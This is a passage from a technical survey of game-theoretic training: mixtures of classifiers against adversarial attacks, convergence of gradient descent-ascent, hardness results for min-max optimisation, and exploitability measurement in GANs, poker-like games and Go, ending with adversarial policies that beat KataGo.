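In every case the mixture did worse than the single network. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and measured accuracy with ARC, using only the adversarially trained network was always best. They later traced this to the second network in BAT, which has no robustness of its own, so η₂ = 1 and the condition for mixing to help is very hard to meet. Perturbations also tend to transfer between networks, which keeps P small.

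These experiments do not refute the theorem of Pinot and colleagues, which assumes that the adversary is penalised for perturbing inputs, whereas PGD and ARC may use the whole perturbation budget without penalty. With two labels and no penalty, some deterministic rule is always at least as good as the mixture. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so a mixture could in principle still be better than any deterministic rule there.

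Meunier and colleagues trained all the members of a mixture against attacks on the whole mixture. On CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8/255, mixtures of ResNet-18 networks beat a single adversarially trained one by just over one percentage point. The attack was a version of AutoPGD, a stronger form of PGD, adapted to mixtures. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. They kept the better of two runs for each setting and cautioned against precise conclusions. If their attack also follows an averaged gradient, it could have the same weakness as adapted PGD. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues consider both groups' training methods inadequate given the 2022 attack results.

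In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that also randomises the attacks during training, and proved that an idealised continuous-time version converges to a mixed equilibrium. Dbouk and Shanbhag's own method, BARRE, aims only to train mixtures that are about as robust as adversarially trained networks and deterministic ensembles but need less computation per input. They report that a deterministic ensemble needs four to five times as much computation to run as a single network, and that one larger adversarially trained network can match the ensemble in both robustness and computation.

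All these figures assume that the attacker gets one attempt per input. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues note that other researchers let the attacker try repeatedly and count a single error as success. An attack that fools a mixture half the time would then have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, whereas a failed attack on a deterministic classifier would fail again each time it was repeated.

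## Whether gradient training reaches the equilibrium

Gradient training can move away from a game's equilibrium even when that equilibrium is the only one. The smallest example is the game with payoff xy, where one player chooses x to minimise the payoff and the other chooses y to maximise it. Its only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Apart from a sign, this is the earlier game between the one-point generator and the discriminators wx, where the payoff was −wg.

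### Circling the equilibrium

In gradient descent-ascent, the players repeatedly take small gradient steps, the minimising player downhill and the maximising player uphill, each changing only its own variable. With the payoff xy and step size η, simultaneous steps lead from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx). If the players alternate, the maximising player uses the new x instead of the old one. The table shows both versions starting from (1, 0) with η = 0.5.

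| Step | Simultaneous (x, y) | Distance from 0 | Alternating (x, y) | Distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1) | 1.25 | (0.75, 0.88) | 1.15 |
| 3 | (0.25, 1.38) | 1.40 | (0.31, 1.03) | 1.08 |
| 4 | (−0.44, 1.5) | 1.56 | (−0.20, 0.93) | 0.95 |

Every simultaneous step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so the players spiral outwards. Smaller steps only slow this down. With a step size of η = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 steps and about 145-fold in 1,000. Alternating steps leave x² + y² − ηxy unchanged, so the players keep moving around an ellipse and never reach the equilibrium.

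Curvature can make the spiral turn inwards. If we add (μ/2)x² − (μ/2)y² to the payoff, a simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by (1 − ημ)² + η², which is below 1 when η is less than 2μ/(1 + μ²). For μ = 0.1, training converges with η = 0.1 but still diverges with η = 0.5.

The extra terms can also move the equilibrium. Suppose the data have mean m and the payoff is w(m − g), so the generator should output g = m. With both terms added, the equilibrium output is m/(1 + μ²), which is 0.99m for μ = 0.1 but m/2 for μ = 1. Penalising only the discriminator's weight w avoids this shift, because w is 0 at the original equilibrium.

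### Cycles in games with hidden convexity

The payoff xy is linear in each player's weight, so hidden convexity alone cannot be enough for convergence. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) analyses hidden bilinear games, in which each player's weights pass through a smooth nonlinear function and the payoff is linear in each player's output.

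The analysis begins with two strategies per player, so that each player's output is a single probability. A player's weights move along a fixed curve, the one that gradient ascent on the player's own output would trace. The opponent affects only the speed and direction of movement along that curve. Training therefore reduces to the movement of two probabilities, f and g, however many weights there are.

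Matching Pennies shows the result. Each player shows heads or tails, one player wins if they match, and at equilibrium both choose heads with probability 1/2. Let each probability be a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, of a single weight. In continuous time, the limit of infinitely small steps, the quantity

1/(f(1 − f)) + 1/(g(1 − g))

never changes. It is 8 at the equilibrium and about 15.1 at f = 0.9, g = 0.5. Training that starts there can never reach the equilibrium, and f swings between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

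Flokas and colleagues proved that such cycles occur from every "safe" start other than the equilibrium itself. A start is safe if neither player begins at a stationary point of its own output and each player's curve passes through its equilibrium probability. With more strategies, and a separate sigmoid for each probability, the motion is Poincaré recurrent, meaning almost every path keeps returning arbitrarily close to its starting point. For the discrete version with sigmoids, they showed that the quantity conserved in continuous time never decreases, so finite steps do not bring the players closer to equilibrium by this measure.

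Averaging over time helps in the game with two strategies, because the averages of f and g converge to the equilibrium probabilities. To use these averages, a player must draw at random from the networks it passed through during training, not average their weights.

Gradient training from an unsafe start can end at a stationary point that is not an equilibrium of the hidden game. If a network's output has a local peak below the value that the equilibrium requires, training may move the weights to that peak, where the slope is zero and they stop changing. Flokas and colleagues constructed games in which this happens from a set of starts with positive probability.

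### When curvature is enough

Two years later, the same three researchers found conditions for convergence. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2021) assumes that the payoff is strictly convex in the minimising player's outputs or strictly concave in the maximising player's. Continuous-time training then converges to an equilibrium of the hidden game from any safe start. The ordinary distance to the equilibrium may rise during training, but a distance that corrects for the slopes of the networks never does.

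One of their examples is a small Wasserstein GAN. The data are squares of normal numbers with standard deviation 1, and the generator squares normal numbers with an adjustable standard deviation α. (A negative α gives the same distribution as a positive one.) The discriminator is vx, with a penalty of v²/2, so the payoff is

(1 − α²)v − v²/2.

With the penalty, gradient training converges to α = 1 or α = −1, both of which reproduce the data, from any starting value of α except 0. A generator that starts at α = 0 stays there because the payoff's slope in α, −2αv, is zero at that point. Without the penalty, training cycles.

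If the hidden payoff lacks curvature, a developer can add penalties of strength λ on both players' outputs. Flokas and colleagues proved that training then converges exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ. They also proved that a small enough λ keeps the equilibrium close to the original one, provided the original payoff's matrix of second derivatives is invertible there. As in the example with mean m, a larger λ speeds up convergence but can move the equilibrium further from the original.

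This theorem requires every output to have its own weights. In an ordinary network, almost every weight affects the outputs for many inputs, so a step that improves one output may worsen another.

### Undoing the network's distortion

*Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* (Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2023) removed the requirement of separate weights by changing the training method. Let J be the Jacobian of a player's network, the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight, and let g be the gradient of the player's loss with respect to its outputs. Ordinary gradient training moves the outputs in the direction −JJᵀg, where the factor JJᵀ can change the direction of the steps and shrink them. Preconditioned hidden gradient descent, the new method, multiplies the weight gradient by the pseudoinverse of JᵀJ. In continuous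 time, the outputs then move in the direction −g, as if the players were choosing them directly.

Preconditioning removes a slowdown that can be very large. A sigmoid with output 0.99 has slope 0.0099, so ordinary training moves the output about 10,000 times more slowly than direct training would.

Sakos and colleagues proved that if the hidden game is strongly convex-concave, the squared error in the outputs shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps with noisy gradients, and exponentially with exact gradients and small enough steps. The preconditioner corrects for the network but does not add curvature that the hidden game lacks, so if the game is merely convex-concave, like xy, the guarantee covers only the average of the outputs. They note that finding network weights that produce this average is generally not feasible.

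The assumptions about the network are strong. J must have full rank everywhere, with its singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks different directions) above a fixed positive bound. The network's possible outputs must also come arbitrarily close to every point of a convex set. Petersen and colleagues showed that networks of fixed size violate this kind of convexity when their outputs are taken over all inputs, though it can hold over a few inputs.

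The experiments used small games with added curvature. Ordinary gradient descent converged slowly and erratically in Matching Pennies. It did not reach the equilibrium in a game where 30 players each decide how often to visit a crowded bar, with five control variables per player. The preconditioned method converged exponentially in both games. It needs the pseudoinverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, which would take a lot of computation for large networks.

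### No method works for every payoff

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives strong evidence that even a better algorithm could not reach an equilibrium without relying on hidden structure. It proves that even deciding whether a smooth game has an approximate pure equilibrium is NP-hard. A simple example of a game without one has the payoff (x − y)², with x and y between 0 and 1. The minimising player wants to match its opponent, and the maximising player wants to get away.

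They therefore considered a weaker requirement, a pair from which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. If the payoff's slope changes at a rate of at most L, such a pair always exists for δ below √(2ε/L). With L = 1 and ε = 0.01, for example, this covers moves of up to about 0.14. Finding such a pair is nevertheless PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, for essentially the same reason that a path with a beginning must also have an end. It includes finding Nash equilibria in two-player games that are not zero-sum, and no one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest problems.

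They also prove, without any unproved assumption, that an algorithm that can only query the payoff and its gradient at chosen points may need a number of queries exponential in the dimension, even when 1/ε and the payoff's other constants grow only polynomially. Minimising a smooth function to a similar local standard takes a number of queries proportional to L/ε, because each downhill step makes measurable progress. Gradient descent-ascent has no such measure of progress in general.

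These proofs used joint constraints, where one player's allowed choices depend on the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) found that the problem is PPAD-hard even for a bilinear payoff when the two players have different constraints. But a GAN has no joint constraints, since the discriminator's weights don't limit which weights the generator can have.

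Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, closed this loophole. They proved PPAD-hardness when each player freely chooses its own numbers between 0 and 1. Their payoff encodes a logical circuit together with a second hard problem, so that any approximate solution either gives consistent values for the circuit or solves the second problem. Three further results followed the same year:

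- *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proved that with separate constraints, too, the number of queries must be exponential in 1/ε or the dimension.
- Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, showed that PPAD-hardness persists when the payoff is a quadratic polynomial and each variable appears in at most three terms.
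- Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026), in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, showed that very high accuracy is hard even when each player chooses a single number. A deterministic algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries, so 100 times more accuracy can take 10 times as many. Finding an exact description of the payoff instead of querying it would not make the problem easy, because it is then hard for CLS, a subclass of PPAD that also contains local minimisation.

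These results concern the worst case, and their proofs use payoffs built to be difficult, so they don't show that any particular GAN is hard to train. They do imply that a convergence guarantee must assume something about the payoff or the networks, unless it allows impractical running times. For instance, Bernasconi and colleagues note that stationary points are reasonably easy to find when the payoff is concave in the maximising player's variables. GANs whose discriminators are weighted sums of fixed features meet this condition.

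### Wide networks and alternating steps

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, chose assumptions about both payoff and network, and obtained a guarantee for two networks with ordinary, shared weights. Let F be the minimising player's network, G the maximising player's, and n the number of training examples for each. The payoff is

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(F(xᵢ)) + Σᵢⱼ F(xᵢ)ᵀ Aᵢⱼ G(x′ⱼ) − Σⱼ ℓ′ⱼ(G(x′ⱼ)).

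The middle sum, with fixed matrices Aᵢⱼ, represents the contest between the players. The individual losses ℓ and ℓ′ must be smooth and strongly convex in the networks' outputs, as the squared error is, and their slopes may grow at most linearly with those outputs. Strong convexity provides the curvature that xy lacks.

Each network has one hidden layer, a smooth activation function, and random Gaussian initial weights. The inputs have length 1, there are at least as many examples as input dimensions, and the data must be well spread across every direction. The players alternate exact gradient steps, with the minimising player moving first.

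The proof relies on the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. A function satisfies it if, for some constant μ > 0, half the squared length of the gradient at every point is at least μ times the difference between the function's value there and its minimum value. Such a function may be non-convex, but its gradient can be zero only at a global minimum. For example, (2θ + sin θ)² curves downwards in places, but its gradient is zero only at its minimum, θ = 0.

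To see how a network can inherit the condition, let g be the slope of the minimising player's payoff in its outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient in the weights is Jᵀg, where J is now the Jacobian of the outputs on all training examples. If σ is the smallest singular value of J, this gradient is at least σ times as long as g. Strong convexity with constant μ gives |g|²/2 ≥ μ × excess, so

|Jᵀg|²/2 ≥ μσ² × excess.

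The same argument works for the maximising player. The payoff therefore satisfies a two-sided PL condition as long as both values of σ stay above zero. Under this condition every stationary point is an equilibrium, so training cannot stop at the false solutions of the 2019 paper or at the saddle points that Berard and colleagues found in GANs.

### Keeping the path short

Random initialisation makes σ positive with high probability, but training could later reduce it to zero. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis rule this out by bounding the total distance the weights move.

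1. The Jacobian changes at a rate of at most some β as the weights move. Within a distance of about σ/(2β) from the start, the smallest singular value therefore stays above half its initial value.
2. Inside this region, the PL condition holds. An earlier theorem of Yang, Kiyavash and He then applies to alternating steps. It uses a potential P, which adds the generator's or other minimising player's worst-case excess over the value of the game to a multiple of what the maximising player could still gain.
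3. The length of step t is at most a constant times c^(t/2)√P₀, where P₀ is the initial potential and c is below 1. These lengths form a geometric series, so their sum is finite. For c = 0.99, it is about 200 times the bound on the first step.
4. If P₀ is small enough, the sum is less than the radius of the region, and the weights never leave it. Small initial weights keep P₀ down, and a wide hidden layer makes the region large enough.

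The theorem behind step 2 uses a much smaller step size for the minimising player than for the maximising player. The maximising player's step size is 1/M and the minimising player's is μ_G²/(18M³), where M is the largest rate at which the payoff's gradient changes and μ_G is the maximising player's PL constant. With M = 10 and μ_G = 1, the step sizes are 0.1 and about 0.00006. The minimising player thus moves slowly while the maximising player stays close to a best reply.

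The conclusion is exponential convergence to an equilibrium, with high probability, if each hidden layer has on the order of

μ²n³/d

units, where d is the input dimension, μ is the strong convexity constant, and the formula omits constants and logarithms. For μ = 1, 1,000 examples of dimension 100 require about 10 million hidden units. Each unit has 100 incoming weights, so the first layer alone has a billion weights. Doubling the number of examples multiplies the width by eight. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the formula gives about 41 billion hidden units and 1.25 × 10^14 first-layer weights.

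Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis compare this with a width of order n for ordinary minimisation. The cubic growth comes from the tighter control that their more general payoff requires, but they do not show that such growth is necessary. They also point out that a small P₀ means the players start "mildly close" to equilibrium. The theorem therefore covers networks so wide that a short movement of the weights is enough, not long training from arbitrary starting points.

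In a related result, the two networks have fixed random weights and the players optimise their inputs. A hidden layer 256 times as wide as the larger of the input and output layers is enough for convergence, given a suitable scale for the weights and a small penalty on the outputs. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps, up to a logarithmic factor. This resembles searching for adversarial inputs to a trained model, except that a trained network's weights are no longer random.

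### The training points and everything else

Such wide networks can produce essentially any outputs on the training examples. This is not an explicit part of the theorem, but it follows when the last layer is linear. If the n examples produce linearly independent patterns of hidden activity, the last-layer weights can be chosen to fit any n outputs. For data in general position, n hidden units are typically enough. So 1,000 units could represent the answer in the example above, and the other 10 million or so serve to guarantee that gradient steps find it.

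On the sample, the limited-capacity game then has the same solution as the unrestricted one. At the end of training, the weight gradient Jᵀg is zero. Since σ is positive, g must be zero too, and because the payoff is strongly convex-concave in the outputs, this can happen only at the unique equilibrium between players who choose their outputs freely. The ability to fit any outputs also supports the theorem's assumption that the game has an equilibrium. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis justify that assumption by citing realisable GANs and the existence theorem of Gidel and colleagues, but this is weaker support because the existence theorem gives only an approximate equilibrium against smaller networks.

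None of this determines what the networks do on new inputs. Two networks can agree on all 1,000 training examples and differ everywhere else, and both would be at the same equilibrium of the training game. The covering argument for finite data does not help, because with a billion weights and ε = 0.1 it requires on the order of 100 billion examples. Since the first layer has about n³ weights, collecting more data and widening the network to match increases the shortfall. Wide networks often do generalise in practice, but an explanation would have to come from how training selects among the networks that fit the data.

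The theorem may also fail to explain how networks learn features, which is part of what makes them useful. Zhao cautions that theorems about "lazy" training, in which a very wide network changes little from its initial state, may explain convergence without explaining this. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis say that they avoid the infinite-width theory usually associated with lazy training. But their weights stay in a region where the Jacobian's smallest singular value is at least half its initial value, so Zhao's concern applies at least in part.

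### Games outside the guarantee

The theorem covers networks with a single fully connected hidden layer, whereas practical networks are usually deep, and many have convolutional or residual layers. It also excludes ReLU, though Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis expect the proof to extend to it. The theorem applies when the players alternate exact gradient steps, but developers often train on random batches and give one player several steps per turn. The paper contains no experiments that indicate how much these differences matter.

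The restriction on the payoff is harder to relax. Self-play and the Wasserstein payoff are linear in each player's model, so they have no strong convexity unless a developer adds a penalty. The penalty may change the solution, and a weak penalty makes training slow. In the paper's informal bound, the number of steps grows with the cube of the ratio of smoothness to strong convexity, so if the strong convexity is ten times weaker, training can take 1,000 times as many steps.

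Standard GANs fall outside the theorem for another reason. Their payoff contains D(G(z)), the discriminator's output at a point the generator produces. In the theorem's payoff, each network receives only fixed inputs, and the networks' outputs are combined in a bilinear term. A discriminator's output is usually a non-convex function of its input, so the GAN payoff is not convex in the generator's outputs. Linear discriminators are an exception, because the payoff −wg has the required form when penalties are added for both players.

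### Training a distribution over networks

One can also train towards a mixed equilibrium by adjusting a probability distribution over each player's weights. The payoff is then linear in each player's strategy, but the size of the space of distributions makes the equilibrium hard to reach.

For finitely many weight settings, a standard method called multiplicative weights raises the probability of settings that have done well and lowers that of the others. The Nash gap is the total that the two players could gain by changing strategy. If the payoff varies by at most 1 and there are M settings, the average strategies after T rounds have a Nash gap of at most 2√(log M/(2T)). For a million 32-bit weights, log M is about 22 million, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 4.4 billion rounds. The main difficulty is the size of each round, which updates 2^(32 million) probabilities.

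*Finding Mixed Nash Equilibria of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Hsieh, Liu and Cevher, 2019) extends this approach to continuous weights. After T exact updates of the distributions, the error is proportional to 1/√T, or to 1/T for a more elaborate version. No computer can store these distributions, so the practical algorithm samples from them by gradient steps with added noise, and replaces the samples with their average to save memory. The convergence rates apply only to the exact updates. Averaging the weights of several good networks can also produce a bad one, as it did with the generators for −1 and +1.

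Particle methods use a finite collection of networks instead. *A Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Domingo-Enrich et al., 2020) gives each network, or particle, a position in weight space and a probability, and updates both by gradient steps. It proves that the collection behaves like a continuous distribution as the number of particles grows. For a version with low noise, it shows that the limiting distribution is an approximate equilibrium. *Two-Scale Gradient Descent Ascent Dynamics Finds Mixed Nash Equilibria of Continuous Games* (Lu, 2022) proves exponential convergence for the noisy game with infinitely many particles if one player moves sufficiently faster than the other.

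Noise lets a particle escape from a poor local solution, but it also blurs the equilibrium. Reducing the noise improves accuracy but can make escapes extremely rare. The typical time to escape grows like e^(h/τ), where h is the height of the barrier and τ is the noise level. With h = 1 and τ = 0.05, this factor is about 500 million.

*An Exponentially Converging Particle Method for the Mixed Nash Equilibrium of Continuous Games* (Wang and Chizat, 2022) avoids the blur by updating the particles' positions and probabilities without noise. The method converges exponentially to the exact mixed equilibrium if the equilibrium is well behaved and the particles start close enough to it. This does not guarantee that training from random weights will get that close. In a GAN, each particle is a complete network, so with 100 generators and 100 discriminators there are 10,000 pairs to evaluate at every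 step.

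## Measuring how far trained players are from the game's value

Few networks in use meet the conditions of a convergence theorem, so researchers usually train the players and then measure how far they are from equilibrium. For a single player the measure is exploitability, which *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines as the amount that a best-responding opponent wins beyond the value of the game. A strategy with zero exploitability is safe against every opponent, but it may win less against a weak one than a strategy designed to exploit that opponent.

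For a pair (w, θ), the Nash gap adds up what each player could gain by its best change:

max over w′ of φ(w′, θ) − min over θ′ of φ(w, θ′).

If the game has a value, the Nash gap is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities. The value cancels out of this sum, so computing the gap doesn't require knowing the value. GAN researchers call the Nash gap the duality gap, while researchers who study card and board games often halve it and call the result exploitability. The Nash gap is at least as large as the order-of-play gap, so it cannot reach zero in a game without a value. In the narrow Gaussian game, for example, no pair has a Nash gap below 0.798.

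### Where a shortfall comes from

A trained generator may miss the value because its architecture cannot represent anything better, because its training sample was unrepresentative, or because optimisation stopped in the wrong place. Let W(θ) be the payoff of the best unrestricted discriminator against generator θ, and let v be the value of the unrestricted game. Let θ_A be the best generator that the architecture allows, and θ_S the generator that would be best if the training sample were the whole distribution. Then

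W(θ) − v = [W(θ_A) − v] + [W(θ_S) − W(θ_A)] + [W(θ) − W(θ_S)].

The brackets are the shortfalls due to representation, experience and optimisation, in that order.

In the two-point game, a generator that outputs +1 with probability r has an exploitability of |2r − 1| against discriminators with values between −1 and 1. Suppose the architecture allows only r ≥ 0.6, 7 of 10 training examples are +1, and training stops at r = 0.75. The total exploitability is then 0.5: 0.2 from representation, 0.2 from experience and 0.1 from optimisation. If training stopped at r = 0.65 instead, the optimisation term would be −0.1, because stopping early would offset part of the error from the unrepresentative sample.

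The split also applies to a program that learns by playing, with the positions it has met in place of the sample. Experience and optimisation are harder to separate there, because changing how the program learns also changes which positions it visits, but representation is easier to isolate. If two training methods use the same architecture and one ends with lower exploitability, the difference cannot come from what the architecture can represent. If an equilibrium is known, the same network can be trained to imitate it, and the exploitability of the imitation is an upper bound on the representation shortfall.

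*PokaiTrainer* (2026) measures only part of its agent's distance from the game's value. The agent plays competitive Pokémon by solving a smaller game at each turn, with a limited menu of moves and a network that estimates the value of later positions. On a payoff scale from −1 to 1, a best response within this smaller game gains only 0.0004 on average, so the solver has converged. The paper notes that this figure puts no limit on the losses from the missing moves or the network's errors. The agent can also become easier to exploit when the solution is converted into play. If it always makes its most probable move instead of drawing one at random according to the solution's probabilities, the best response gains 0.117.

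### Why a trained opponent gives only a lower bound

Nobody can compute an exact best response in a large game, so researchers usually freeze a player and train a new opponent against it. The new opponent may miss the best response because its architecture cannot represent it or because training does not find it. Its winnings are at most those of a true best response, so they are a lower bound on the frozen player's exploitability. The player may therefore be highly exploitable even if the new opponent wins little.

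The two-point game shows how loose the bound can be. If the generator always outputs 0 and the discriminator is wx with w = 0, the Nash gap measured with linear discriminators is zero, although an unrestricted discriminator would score 2. Training the linear discriminator for longer, or from more starting points, would not change the measured gap.

The same caution applies to the gradient search for a best reply in Colonel Blotto, and to the early attacks on randomised image classifiers, whose results a better attack overturned. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *NashPG* that, in their own tests on large games, the tightness of the bound depends on how well the opponent trains.

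### Duality gaps in GANs

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) proposed the Nash gap as a counterpart to the test loss in ordinary learning in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*. They proved that if both players have unlimited capacity, the gap is at least the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. Their payoff is half that of the original GAN, so the best discriminator against a generator with distribution q achieves a payoff of −log 2 + JSD(p, q), where p is the data distribution. Against any fixed discriminator, the generator could copy the data, which would keep the payoff at or below −log 2. Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the bound.

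The true gap is at least as large as both the divergence and the estimated gap, but the estimated gap can be smaller than the divergence. For example, when the generator is the fair coin, the data are normal, and the discriminators are built from x and x², the estimated gap can be 0 while the divergence is log 2.

To estimate the gap, Grnarova and colleagues copy the current discriminator and train the copy against the frozen generator for a fixed number of steps. They do the same for the generator, then subtract one payoff from the other. They divide the data into three sets: one to train the GAN, one to train the copies and one to compute the payoffs. Without separate test data, a discriminator could score well by memorising examples, and the result would no longer be a lower bound.

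On mixtures of Gaussians, the estimate fell to zero when training converged and stayed large or oscillated when the generator kept jumping between clusters. When a GAN trained on handwritten digits settled on a single digit, the estimate was steady but above zero. The table shows results for four GANs on CIFAR-10. FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares features that a pretrained classifier extracts from real and generated images. Lower FID is better. The last column shows the discriminator copy's payoff, computed with the original GAN payoff function.

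| GAN | FID | Inception score | Estimated Nash gap | Payoff of the trained discriminator copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating loss | 28.65 | 7.10 | 2.36 | −1.07 |
| With spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 7.78 | 0.21 | −1.31 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 7.75 | 0.23 | −1.30 |
| WGAN-GP | 72.23 | 4.93 | 4.53 | −0.20 |

All four measures rank the models in the same order. No discriminator could score above −1.386 against a perfect generator, so the best model appears to be within 0.08 of the game's value. If the discriminator were unrestricted, that gap would mean a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.04, out of a possible 0.69. The true divergence may be much larger, since separately trained discriminators can often distinguish GAN samples from real images.

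The Nash gap also combines the quality of the generator with that of the discriminator. For the unregularised GAN with the non-saturating loss, the gap's correlation with FID was only 0.32, compared with 0.88 for the discriminator copy's payoff. Grnarova and colleagues suspect that the discriminator was getting worse while the generator improved. The discriminator copy's payoff is the better measure of the generator alone.

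Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, criticised the way this estimate searches for better replies. The copies start from the current weights and follow the gradient. If both gradients are zero there, the copies never move, so the estimate is zero even if the point is not an equilibrium. For example, with the earlier payoff −θ² + 5wθ − w², both gradients are zero at w = θ = 0, yet the minimising player could lower the payoff from 0 to −1 by moving to θ = 1.

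Sidheekh and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the weights before the search begins. From θ = 0.01, gradient steps lead away from 0 and reveal the gain. This matters for GANs because Berard and colleagues found trained generators at saddle points of this kind. However, gradients in real training are rarely exactly zero, and when Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminator, ordinary training lowered the payoff from the start. The noise also doesn't help the search reach a better reply beyond a barrier, so the new estimate still cannot distinguish a local equilibrium from a full one.

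Both versions use zero as the target, which is wrong for a GAN without an equilibrium. The review *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) mentions a later measure, the proximal duality gap, which is intended to apply to GANs more generally.

### Exact exploitability in small games

Some games with hidden information are small enough for a computer to find the true best response. *NashDreamer* (2026), for instance, first turns its network into a complete strategy by querying it at every information state, meaning everything a player may have observed up to a given decision. It then works backwards through the whole game tree to find each player's best response. This gives an exact result for that strategy without training an opponent or sampling.

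Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) made this measurement practical for five games with roughly 6 million to 27 million information states in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. They write the two players' strategies as vectors x and y, which contain probabilities for sequences of each player's own actions. The expected payoff is then xᵀAy for a fixed matrix A. This is linear in each vector, and one pass through a player's information states finds the best reply. The calculation takes less than two minutes.

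Two of the games are Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Abrupt Dark Hex, a version of the connection game Hex on a 3 × 3 board. Players cannot see each other's moves in either game, and in Abrupt Dark Hex a player who tries to play on an occupied cell loses their turn. The table compares methods that store a separate strategy for every information state with methods that train networks.

| Method | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Dark Hex |
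|---|---|---|
| Table, discounted CFR | 0.0004 | 0.0010 |
| Table, CFR+ | 0.0016 | 0.0012 |
| Table, fictitious play | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Network, magnetic mirror descent | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |
| Networks, PSRO, at the best tenth of settings | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, so an exploitability of 0.20 means that an opponent can win 60% of games if there are no draws. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) repeatedly goes through the game and shifts probability towards actions that would have done better. In fictitious play, each player replies to the average of its opponent's past strategies. Magnetic mirror descent is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts a network towards actions that led to good results, but it also pulls the network towards random play. PSRO trains a growing population of networks, each against a mixture of earlier ones.

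The network trained with magnetic mirror descent is hundreds of times more exploitable than the best table. The network's figures are approximate. The appendix defines exploitability without halving it, so the table-based figures may need to be halved, which would widen the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a network, because the table-based methods worked with exact payoffs for 512 iterations, while the networks trained on 10 million sampled steps in games with 20 to 29 billion states. Fictitious play did only slightly better than the network, even though it has no representation shortfall.

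Other results point more clearly to training. In ordinary 3 × 3 Dark Hex, the first player has a strategy that always wins, and several PSRO settings found an exact equilibrium with some random seeds but not with others. The networks could therefore represent an equilibrium in this game, so the failures came from training. The reward for random play also had a large effect. Policy-gradient methods did best on average when its weight was between 0.05 and 0.2, but the defaults in popular software libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Preliminary runs suggested that exploitability would keep falling after 10 million steps, though longer training adds both experience and optimisation.

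In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Farina (2026) identified one source of the optimisation shortfall. Policy-gradient methods usually estimate how good an action was from the moves that happened to follow it. At equilibrium those moves are still random, so the noise in the estimate never disappears. Fan and Farina average over the possible next moves instead. In three games of similar size, this lowered exact exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned alternatives and took about 5% more computation.

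In larger games, researchers often resort to matches against other programs. Fan and Farina also played a million hands of no-limit poker against Slumbot, a strong poker program, and won by a small margin. That result measures strength against one opponent and gives little information about how much a best response would win. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such tests can reward brittle programs that exploit one opponent's peculiar mistakes. *PokaiTrainer* describes an agent that is competitive against fixed opponents but can be exploited by an opponent that knows its strategy and works out the best reply one decision at a time, however the agent chooses its moves.

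Head-to-head matches are still somewhat useful. In the large games that Yu and colleagues studied, they ranked the training methods in broadly the same order as tests against trained opponents did. Both tests are imperfect, but their agreement gives some reassurance about the ranking, though less about the absolute distance from equilibrium.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information, so perfect play does not require randomness. Go programs learn mostly by self-play, and KataGo, the strongest open-source program, far surpasses the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

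Their first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. After they blocked this, training produced a cyclic attack, in which the adversary gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

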